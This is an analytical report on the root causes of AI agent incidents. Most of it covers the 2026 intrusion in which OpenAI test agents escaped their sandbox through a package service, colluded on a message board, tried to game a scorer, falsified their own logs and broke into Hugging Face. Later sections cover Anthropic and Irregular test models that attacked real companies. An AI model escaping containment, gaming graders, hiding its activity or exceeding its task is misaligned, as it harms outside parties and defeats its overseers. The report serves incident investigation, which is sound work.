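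The test is strict and probably misses some causes. If each version had only five repeats, the intervals would be so wide that they would overlap unless harmful choices fell from five to none. A change that lowered the rate from 100% to 40% would not count as a cause.

### Was the harmful step the decisive one?

The step that does the damage may come after the decision that led to it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that reads a planted instruction, decides to grant a refund, issues it and then writes a polite confirmation. The call that issues the refund only carries out the choice made one step earlier.

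Shah's method has the agent redo a given step many times, continuing from there each time, and compares the outcomes with the original. An early, irrelevant step can seem important because the agent also redoes every later step. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new choice still changes the outcome by more than chance would, after which the agent is committed.

Wang and colleagues cut each session at the first harmful step. By then, the agent may have written out a plan that a new warning does not undo. Some of the 42 sessions in which nothing helped might have gone differently after a change several steps earlier, so the model's decision may have been less fixed than the test suggests.

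Sometimes two steps cause the harm together, and their separate effects can't be added. Suppose the dental agent built the package from the whole folder and then skipped a check of its contents, and the leak required both mistakes. Suppose also that if the agent made either choice again, it would make the same mistake 30% of the time, independently of the other choice. Redoing one choice lowers the chance of a leak from 100% to 30%, so each seems to account for 70 percentage points, or 140 together. Redoing both lowers it to 9%, a fall of 91 points.

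The Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing credit, solves this by averaging over both orders. Having the agent make a choice again lowers the chance of a leak by 70 points (from 100% to 30%) if that choice is redone first, and by 21 points (from 30% to 9%) if it is redone second. Each choice therefore gets 45.5 points, and the two add up to 91. In a constructed example of this kind, Shah's program estimated 44 and 45. Shah has tested the method only on artificial cases with known answers. An investigator looking for a repair rarely needs the split, since preventing either bad choice would have prevented the leak.

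Having a language model read the transcript and name the decisive step is much easier, but Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% on one benchmark. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) explain in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label assigned to a finished transcript can't separate a cause from something that merely occurs alongside the failure. For instance, if the dental agent had uploaded the whole folder in every earlier release, a reader who saw only Friday's transcript could easily blame the upload, even though it had been harmless until someone put the key in the folder.

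### Restoring a real session

A firm with its own records may be able to restart the actual session partway through instead of reconstructing it from a news report, but the restart has to be accurate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points, restored it, and used a fixed script in place of a model. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools randomly failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the saved copy left out the position in the random-number sequence that decided which calls would fail.

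Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend continuing the restored session with nothing changed and comparing it with the original. Comparing restored copies only with each other would have missed the error in their test. The test's final result was the same every time, so it isn't clear how often such errors would alter a finding.

Canale and Soulis use a similar control, which they call a placebo. They restore the state just before a chosen step, replace one action, and let the same agent continue five times. They then subtract the success rate of five continuations that begin with the agent's original action, to remove any success the agent would have had on a second attempt anyway. They warn that a correction that works may not address the earliest cause. At the dental firm, deleting the settings file just before the upload would have prevented the leak, but the key would have been back in the folder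 the next time someone set up the tests.

### How far a result applies to the original incident

The experiments run in invented environments, and another builder may create a different one from the same report. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the versions they had built. Harm occurred in 11 of 30 sessions with the new versions and 11 of 33 with the old, but the two versions gave the same result on whether an incident repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases. The overall harm rates therefore look fairly dependable, while the result for any one incident depends a lot on how the builder filled in the missing details.

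Twelve replications did not reproduce the harm with any model. Seven of them involve destructive commands or cloud operations, and the reports on those incidents omit most of what happened before the command. A negative result in such a case may mean that the blamed cause was wrong, or that the replication lacks whatever led the agent to the harmful action. In an investigation report, it is safest to list the cause as unconfirmed and to include the upper bound on the harm rate and the details that the replication's builders had to guess.

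Some positive results are also doubtful. In 7 of the replications that reproduced, 5 of which were rated as supported, no control passed the check that it differed only in the hazard. Some of these controls lacked the whole path by which the harm happens, so part of the measured effect may come from the faulty control. Models may also recognise famous incidents from their training data. The researchers showed three models how each replication begins, and the models could identify the real event behind only 12. Those 12 reproduced about as often as the rest, so recognition probably did not affect the totals much.

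Real products caused much less harm than the overall rates would suggest. The researchers ran ten of the destructive cases in two shipped coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both caused harm in all three sessions of one case, where the agent copied empty placeholders for files stored in Apple's iCloud, then deleted the originals. Neither caused harm in the 27 sessions of the other nine cases, and in the Replit case both stopped to ask permission. The products' safeguards don't seem to explain this, because the same two models did about as little harm in the researchers' simpler harness, where 3 and 4 of 30 sessions were harmful.

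With three sessions per case, a case that showed no harm could still have a harm rate as high as 56%. Pooling all 27 harm-free sessions lowers that upper limit to about 12%. No one ran Gemini 3.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two models with the highest harm rates, in these products.

The low rates also don't rule out the shared database as a cause of Lemkin's loss in July 2025, since separate databases would have prevented it. Rebuilding the case with a current model shows how likely the setup is to cause the same loss today, which matters most to firms that still use it.

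## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, analysed in full

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the computers behind Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI, Hugging Face, two outside research groups and JFrog, which makes the software through which the agents escaped, have published evidence about the intrusion.

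The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks for an attack that exploits it. The agent proves success by submitting a flag, which is secret text that it should be able to read only after the attack works. In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI explains that it had switched off the filters that stop its products from helping with attacks, to measure the models' maximum capability.

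OpenAI relied on sandboxes with no direct internet connection to contain the agents. The agents had to install packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a JFrog service that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies. OpenAI ran Artifactory on its own machines for many sandboxes, and many agents logged in with the same credential.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI research model, which the company calls highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

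### The timeline

OpenAI's record of the agents misusing Artifactory begins almost three months before the intrusion. All dates are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file of its own to Artifactory for the first time |
| 8 May | An agent in training can't complete a task offline, tries to reach the internet through Artifactory and fails |
| 12–13 May | An agent leaves a note asking for a missing file, and other agents find such notes and add their own |
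| 26 May | Agents reach outside sites through Artifactory; at about this time an internal team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents obtain administrator rights over Artifactory |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 4 July | The agents' activity makes Artifactory unavailable |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds the takeover, rebuilds the service and restarts its cybersecurity tests |
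| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents extract credentials from a Hugging Face server, then run commands on it |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to groups of servers and copy private data |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the intruders |
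| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own infrastructure |
| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials and make the link |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

The account of events before 7 July comes almost entirely from OpenAI. From 9 July there are two sets of logs, which differ in places. The agents based their attack in a poorly protected application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents were running commands in that application as administrator from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI puts the first command at 08:30 and the first administrator rights at 11:34.

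The gap is only about an hour for a later event, the theft of a credential that opened several groups of Hugging Face servers. A clock error would shift both events by the same amount. Each company probably lists the first instance it could confirm. As with LiteLLM, the earlier time is safer to use.

News reports have also compressed the timeline. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. In OpenAI's own account, a team noticed the behaviour around 26 May, and on-call staff advised a month later, on 27 June, that the test need not stop. OpenAI doesn't explain what the team did with its observation in the meantime.

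### The scale of the attack

Wijk and colleagues attribute the 70,000 messages and files to about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes thousands of collaborating agents, more than the transcripts support.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) initially attributed the intrusion to one autonomous agent system working through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. Hundreds of agents with separate tasks looked like one attacker because they shared bases, tools and stolen credentials. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, 44% of them on Saturday 11 July.

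Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the intruders accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The two accounts are compatible because Hugging Face's own source code isn't customer content.

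According to noze, Hugging Face's review also found no unauthorised changes to its code, but OpenAI describes an agent that altered a private repository and opened a draft change, which never reached the live product. The review's finding presumably refers to what remained afterwards. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that even if no unauthorised package shipped, the intruders may still have been able to change one.

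### Behaviour: unsolvable tasks and rewarded shortcuts

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

An agent with an unsolvable task can give up or look for another way to get a passing score, and OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence, which is useful in long projects. Agents were more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason more before they had to finish.

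This makes the 93% harder to interpret. Agents with unsolvable tasks probably worked longest, so they had the most time to find the board. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could run the test once without the 198 tasks and once with a lower limit on reasoning, but it has published no such comparison.

The number of unsolvable tasks is also uncertain. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks, or about 270 to 360, can't be solved through the intended weakness. If so, models have at some point given correct answers to roughly 70 to 160 tasks that can't be solved as intended. Either the estimate is too high, or some of those answers came from shortcuts. OpenAI's scoring would not have shown which, because it didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag.

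OpenAI's training had rewarded shortcuts too. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the setup, copied the original, and received a positive score, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that such cheating and attempts to break out of the task environment became more common during the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised contact between agents stayed roughly flat, but more serious contact, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

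Part of that training took place while agents could leave notes in Artifactory and reach the internet through it. A containment failure in May therefore helped produce the behaviour seen in July. Closing the hole later did not undo whatever the model had learned from using it.

Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, relaying Fortune, cites an analysis of the scoring by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. An agent that admitted it couldn't solve a task got the same failing grade as one caught cheating, so trying to cheat carried no extra penalty. Knox considers this a probable cause of the behaviour, though not the only one.

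The agents' instructions may also have contributed to the intrusion. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models broke into systems outside their task during ExploitGym. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the instructions and harness from its coding product instead of the short, general instructions it gives research models. However, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't give the original rate or the number of runs.

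The instructions for ExploitGym already told agents to use only the intended weakness. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and joined anyway to help the other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. At least one agent refused after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious, according to the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong.

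### What the agents were looking for

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's report similarly describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. Wijk and colleagues instead think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the joint findings, mainly argues that the agents already had the answers, because they had developed a universal way to produce flags within four hours. But under the instructions, a flag counted only if it was obtained by the intended method, and the agents assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check. They therefore looked for ways to make a false solution appear genuine, and hoped that other test runs stored at Hugging Face would show how the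 scorer decided. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, so investigators have to compare transcripts with other evidence.

The second explanation has better evidence. Hugging Face could see which files the agents took, and a dataset of solutions looks like something an agent would steal to cheat. Wijk and colleagues could also read what the agents wrote before each step. As with EchoLeak, written reasoning is imperfect evidence of a cause, and the 700 agents may not all have had the same aim.

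The right fix depends on what the agents wanted. If they wanted answers, keeping solutions off any site they could reach would have removed the motive. If they wanted to understand the scorer, that fix would have changed little, and a better one would let an agent report that a task can't be solved and give it more credit for doing so than for cheating.

The agents were also trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist in the form they assumed. If they had submitted their flags, they would probably have passed, and many would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. The false claim in the instructions therefore meets the definition of a root cause for much of the attack. But telling the agents that nobody checks would have made cheating easier, so the sensible fix is to build the check.

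### Containment: one shared service and one shared credential

OpenAI's sandbox design relied on Artifactory, an internal package service, being harmless. The sandboxes couldn't reach the internet, but Artifactory could, and the agents could send it requests. The agents found server-side request forgery flaws, which let someone who can't reach a site get a server to contact it for them.

OpenAI closed the route the agents had used in June, but the agents found another within a day of the restart. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that JFrog's release notes for a new version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff.

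OpenAI couldn't have patched flaws that nobody knew about, so a particular flaw is a poor candidate for the root cause of the intrusion. OpenAI could have used a different setup, such as a package service with a fixed set of packages and no outside connection. That would have made some tasks harder to run, because agents couldn't have installed packages missing from the set. But the test was designed to measure how well agents find and exploit software flaws, so putting a complicated program with internet access within their reach was risky.

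Sharing the service caused a second problem because Artifactory isn't designed to hide users' activity from one another. Agents in separate sandboxes could see traces of each other's downloads, which led to the message board. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. Some agents took risks that were likely to ruin their own task so that others could learn from the result.

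The shared credential is a weaker candidate for a root cause of the July intrusion. In May the agents used it to leave notes, and on 26 June they used it with another flaw to gain administrator rights. OpenAI removed it from new runs on 5 and 6 July, but the agents had a new message board by 8 July. By then they needed only the access required to install packages. Giving each agent its own credential with the same rights would probably not have stopped the June takeover, but it would have made it much easier to tell which runs were responsible.

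### Response: what people knew and when

People at OpenAI noticed parts of the problem three times before the intrusion. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and correctly worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. On-call staff then advised that the test could continue.

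On 5 July, after the outage, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a takeover. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not then know about the message board or understand its importance. The 27 June finding had evidently not reached them. They treated the event as a compromised server, made a partial repair and restarted the tests on 7 July.

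The decision to restart on 7 July is a better candidate for the root cause than the advice of 27 June, because it was the last point at which a person clearly could have prevented the attack. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June and made the same partial repair, it might have restarted a week earlier and had the same intrusion. Stopping would have helped only if someone had then asked why the agents were co-operating and looking for a way out. An investigator would need to know who decided to restart, what they had read and whether they could have refused. OpenAI's report doesn't cover this, and the company says it is still reviewing its response.

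The first alert came on a Saturday, and the alerts on 5 and 19 July came on Sundays. OpenAI doesn't say whether weekend staffing affected the response. Comparing who was on duty with who later needed the information would be worthwhile.

No alert led OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert of 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Some of them ran on a different model and had regained administrator rights with material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage. At the time, OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning focused on staff using models for coding and covered research runs less well. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI revised that monitor after studying the incident, so the claim doesn't show how well it would detect a different incident.

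The companies also took several days to connect their investigations. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same event (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

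Hugging Face's evidence also included the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service. Neither company has said when Hugging Face noticed the name. If it did so before 16 July, someone could have linked the intrusion to OpenAI four days earlier.

### Hugging Face's own conditions

The agents got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets. It had two weaknesses, one that exposed the server's files and one that let text in a dataset's settings run as code. ZenML, a software company, traces the danger to the flexibility of this processing. Hugging Face accepted settings from any user and processed them on production servers that held secrets and could reach internal networks. Many users presumably want that flexibility, but the processing could have run on machines with no secrets.

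The agents needed an account to upload a dataset. They tried to create accounts, but OpenAI has seen no sign that they succeeded, so they probably relied on other people's tokens. The 14 tokens they shared on 10 July came from a public dataset on Hugging Face. The tokens' owners had exposed them, but Hugging Face could have searched its public pages for working tokens and cancelled them.

Once inside, the agents moved mostly by using valid credentials. One stolen credential belonged to a connector account that several groups of servers shared. According to noze, a configuration mistake made years earlier had given that account full administrator rights. The agents also found a key that Hugging Face used to sign its access tokens, so they could make new valid tokens. Short token expiry times are little help once an intruder has the signing key. Another key let the agents join the company's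 private network, where they could reach 181 devices.

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had fixed "the root vulnerability", meaning the weaknesses in dataset processing. Those weaknesses were the root cause of the first break-in, but the wider theft also had a root cause in how much the credentials gave access to. OpenAI reports that one agent downloaded a private CyberGym file with a token made from the stolen signing material. That would not have worked if there had been no way to get from the dataset servers to the signing key.

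The detection system produced signals, but nobody combined them in time. The first disclosure credits the discovery to alert-correlation software, while the later timeline says the alerts were not properly correlated during the attack. Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late. The intruders were inside for about two and a half days, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* notes that they rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a path. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

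Hugging Face's investigators then had trouble reading the logs because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. A simple search found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets, and cancelling only those would have left the rest working. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked requests to help decode the attack because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own machines.

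### Which conditions mattered most

| Condition | Who could change it | What would probably have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable tasks | OpenAI and the test's creators | Far fewer agents would have looked for another way |
| A package service with internet access | OpenAI | The agents could not have left by this route |
| One service for many sandboxes | OpenAI | Agents would have worked alone, and one might still have got in |
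| The restart on 7 July | OpenAI | No attack that weekend, though perhaps a later one |
| Exposed user tokens that still worked | The tokens' owners and Hugging Face | The agents could not have uploaded their datasets |
| Dataset processing next to production secrets | Hugging Face | The uploads would have exposed little |
| Credentials that reached too far | Hugging Face | The intrusion would have stayed on the dataset servers |

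The intrusion required the internet route, the working tokens and the exposed processing servers together (an AND gate), so removing any one of them would have stopped it. On the available evidence, the shared service was only a contributing factor, because single agents found both the tokens and the first way in. The unsolvable tasks were probably a root cause, but nobody has tested this by removing them.

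Researchers cited by Axios argue that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This is consistent with the AND gate, where one good control would have been enough, because the agents tried thousands of actions and replaced one route with another, as they did after the repair of early July. Reducing the number of agents that search at all would also protect other companies, including those whose weaknesses OpenAI can't fix.

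However, containment is the more dependable fix for an organisation running such a test next week, because OpenAI can check whether a machine has a route to the internet but can't yet prove that a model has lost the habit.

### "Rare and unexpected"

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", naming impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents. All three were present by 13 May. An agent that lacked a file its task required left a note for others. Another agent that needed the same file kept searching, guessed that Hugging Face might hold it, and tried to get it with someone else's exposed token. These events followed essentially the same pattern as those in July, but without a break-in.

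OpenAI may have discovered the May episode only when it went back through its records, so it isn't fair to treat every timeline entry as an ignored warning. The three occasions when staff noticed something are a stronger basis for criticism. The combination may have been rare as a share of all runs, but by 7 July it should not have surprised OpenAI. OpenAI partly concedes this, writing that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

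The phrase also covers only the models' behaviour. It leaves out the open route through Artifactory and the finding that never reached the leaders, which were ordinary weaknesses in design and communication. Both had lasted for weeks.

### How the investigations compare

| Investigation | Scope | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April to 20 July, its models and systems | Its own logs, transcripts and training records | It investigated itself, and its review of the response is unfinished |
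| Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July, its own systems | Its logs and the agents' logs from the outside base | It couldn't see the agents' reasoning |
| Wijk and colleagues | 26 June to 13 July, the agents' behaviour | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and talks with nine researchers | They had six days, and OpenAI set the scope |
| JFrog | Flaws in Artifactory | Flaws that OpenAI reported | Product flaws can't explain why OpenAI relied on the service |

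Breached.Company, a security news site, counts four independent accounts that corroborate one another, but they are not fully independent. OpenAI supplied the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, and it reported the Artifactory flaws to JFrog. The agreement between OpenAI and Hugging Face is the most useful because they began with separate logs and had different interests.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, but it did withhold some details of how the research model was trained and used. Their scope excluded the earlier training incidents, the quality of the safeguards and OpenAI's response. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so they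 couldn't examine the weeks in which staff noticed the warnings.

Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, because the transcripts were often millions of tokens long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The researchers caught several errors, expect that others remain, and worry that the summaries were too charitable to the agents they described.

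According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough independent investigation needs the ability to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data. In this case the investigators could interview staff and read transcripts, but they couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking up a dangerous model is sensible, but nobody can currently reproduce the incident with the model that caused most of it. A matched control with GPT-5.6 Sol is still possible, though it would provide less evidence about the other 95% of the agents.

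One reader on LessWrong called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport-accident investigators have, guaranteed by law if necessary. OpenAI has since announced deeper access for METR and three other evaluators. That access is for assessing current models and training, so it may not help answer questions about the July intrusion.

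### What remains unexplained

Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes OpenAI's July statement, which called the research model a pre-release model. In August OpenAI called it a prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI hasn't explained the change. The distinction may have legal consequences, since Constantin reports that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the model would have contributed indirectly to products, for example by producing training data.

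The reason the attack faded is also unclear. Wijk and colleagues don't know why many agents' runs, including those of all the main co-ordinators they had identified, ended at about the same time, around the start of 12 July. Activity against Hugging Face dropped the next morning, more than a day before Hugging Face cut off the rest. If the runs stopped on a schedule, the defenders were partly lucky, and the same agents might have done much more damage with more time.

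Official inquiries have so far added allegations. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, and blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report based on NBC News, the complaint accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing risky models in an unsafe environment, ignoring warnings and misleading the public. OpenAI allegedly told investigators about more than 80 such incidents but made only 27 public.

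If a court accepts that figure, it will be much harder to call the July behaviour rare. But the count can't show whether the behaviour was rare without a definition of "loss of control", because the term could cover both a failed attempt to open a blocked website and an intrusion into another company.

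## Test environments that reached real systems

OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws in a package service to escape their sandbox. In four other cases, made public between July and September 2026, models acted against real people and companies during cybersecurity tests without having to break out. Three happened in tests built by Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that AI developers hire to test their models. The fourth happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models.

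| Case | What connected the test to the world | The model's instructions | What it did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internet access that staff thought was off | It was in a simulation with no internet access | Broke into real systems in seven runs | Anthropic, reviewing old transcripts |
| Google | Unintended internet access | A fictional target's name and internal addresses, by Irregular's account | Entered three organisations' systems, then stopped | Unclear, though Irregular describes a notification in late July |
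| Meta | Unintended internet access | As for Google | Compromised real systems | Unclear |
| AISI | Internet access left on deliberately | Nothing on what was off limits online | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | AISI's general security monitoring |

### Defeating a boundary or finding none

Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, compares the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google incidents. OpenAI's agents got past a boundary that its engineers had meant to hold. The Anthropic and Google models found live access that nobody had intended, so they had no boundary to get past. At AISI, staff had chosen to leave internet access on.

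Before each test, an engineer could have tried to open a public website from inside the sandbox. In the Anthropic test where the model's own machine had a direct internet connection, the page would have loaded, and the engineer could have corrected the setting before any model ran. The missing check is therefore a root cause of that incident. The check would have changed nothing at OpenAI, where the page would not have loaded and the engineer would have wrongly concluded that the sandbox was sealed, or at AISI, where the page was meant to load.

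She would also have had to check more than one machine. Another Anthropic model reached the internet with credentials it found inside the exercise, and two more did so through machines in the exercise. "Misconfiguration" covers at least three openings at Anthropic's contractor, and closing one would have left the others open.

Siddik (2026) also warns in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* that the OpenAI and Anthropic records do not establish a common technical root cause. Headlines about models "escaping" hide this difference and suggest that the remedy is a stronger sandbox, but that would not have helped where the connection was already open.

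### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents the company found when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. All three came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a fictional target to retrieve a hidden flag.

In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that told a fictional company's new developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model worked out that the company's machines would install any package it published under that name. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, which it needed to open an e-mail account. It then found a free e-mail provider that PyPI accepted, registered a PyPI account and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen real systems ran the package before PyPI removed it less than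 an hour later. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of them leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter that company's live database.

Anthropic isn't sure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution. If they did, closing the network would have made the task impossible unless they had also supplied a simulated registry.

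In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find its flag and then attacked a real company because the company's name was almost the same as the fictional target's. It gained access to several hundred rows of production data, and in one run it deleted a user's account. An internal research model's target disappeared when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. While searching for it, the model broke into a neighbouring system, and it stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

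In September Anthropic added an incident from January that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. During the run, it tried to give up seven more times, and it also took over a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

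### Why Anthropic changed its verdict

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", largely because the models had written that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

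Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the package incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now blames the open connection and two faults in the models. One is recklessness, and the other is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

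The model's written reasoning can also mislead software that looks for misbehaviour. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, commands and results, the monitor flagged about half. Investigators should probably read a transcript both with and without the reasoning.

The open connection was a root cause of all four incidents, since none would have happened without it. Irregular and Anthropic could both have checked for it. The model's behaviour is a second root cause for Anthropic, at least in the Mythos 5 case, because Anthropic chose how to train the model. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises meant to teach appropriate boundaries, such as tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released the other version, partly because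 employees found it much more usable, and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

A later branch of the model, trained with more such exercises, scored about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. However, these scores come from simulated scenarios, and Anthropic hasn't shown that the later branch would have left PyPI alone. It also found no single root cause for the bias.

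### One contractor, several companies

Irregular ran the Google test in May. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, told reporters that Gemini believed the websites were within the scope of its test. Gemini guessed a password in one case and used publicly exposed credentials in the other two. Google said that Gemini stopped all three times.

Raftari treats the Gemini details as provisional because they rest on statements to the press. Even if they are accurate, Gemini stopped only after it had logged in. Stopping then may have limited the damage, but Gemini had already entered each organisation's systems without permission. Finding a key in a public place does not give a person permission to use it, and a check before login would have had to enforce that rule.

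Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all named Irregular's test environment in their statements, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'*. OpenAI blamed a "testing environment misconfiguration" for an incident separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, which was disclosed on 4 August, according to ComplexDiscovery.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem mainly to internet access and a badly chosen name. Its engineers had invented a company for an exercise about a malicious employee, and their background check missed a little-known real domain with the same name. The real site was poorly protected, and models from several customers mistook it for part of the challenge. Irregular says this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. That rate probably understates the risk when a model is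 stuck, because it includes runs where models solved the challenge early.

Irregular also says that every disclosure refers to one underlying issue from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says that each of its incidents involved a different scenario. Woodward, a critic quoted in The Record, objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right, and the separate openings in Anthropic's tests suggest that even the shared root cause should be split into several.

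The shared contractor explains why similar breaches occurred at several companies within months, as one supplier's stolen tokens explain the Salesloft thefts, but it did not cause any of the breaches by itself. The more useful cause is that neither side confirmed the setup. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, while Irregular considers controlled access essential to some realistic tests. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Irregular now plans to document each challenge's setup with its customers. Either company could have asked for a written list of which connections should be open, and checking it before each run would probably have exposed the mistake.

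Monitoring also failed on both sides. Better monitoring might not have prevented the January incident, but the research model later left its test environment by the same route as Opus 4.6. If someone had noticed the incident in January, a review would have closed that route and probably found the other openings before the tests in April and May. The missed detection was therefore a contributing factor in the first incident and a root cause of at least one later incident.

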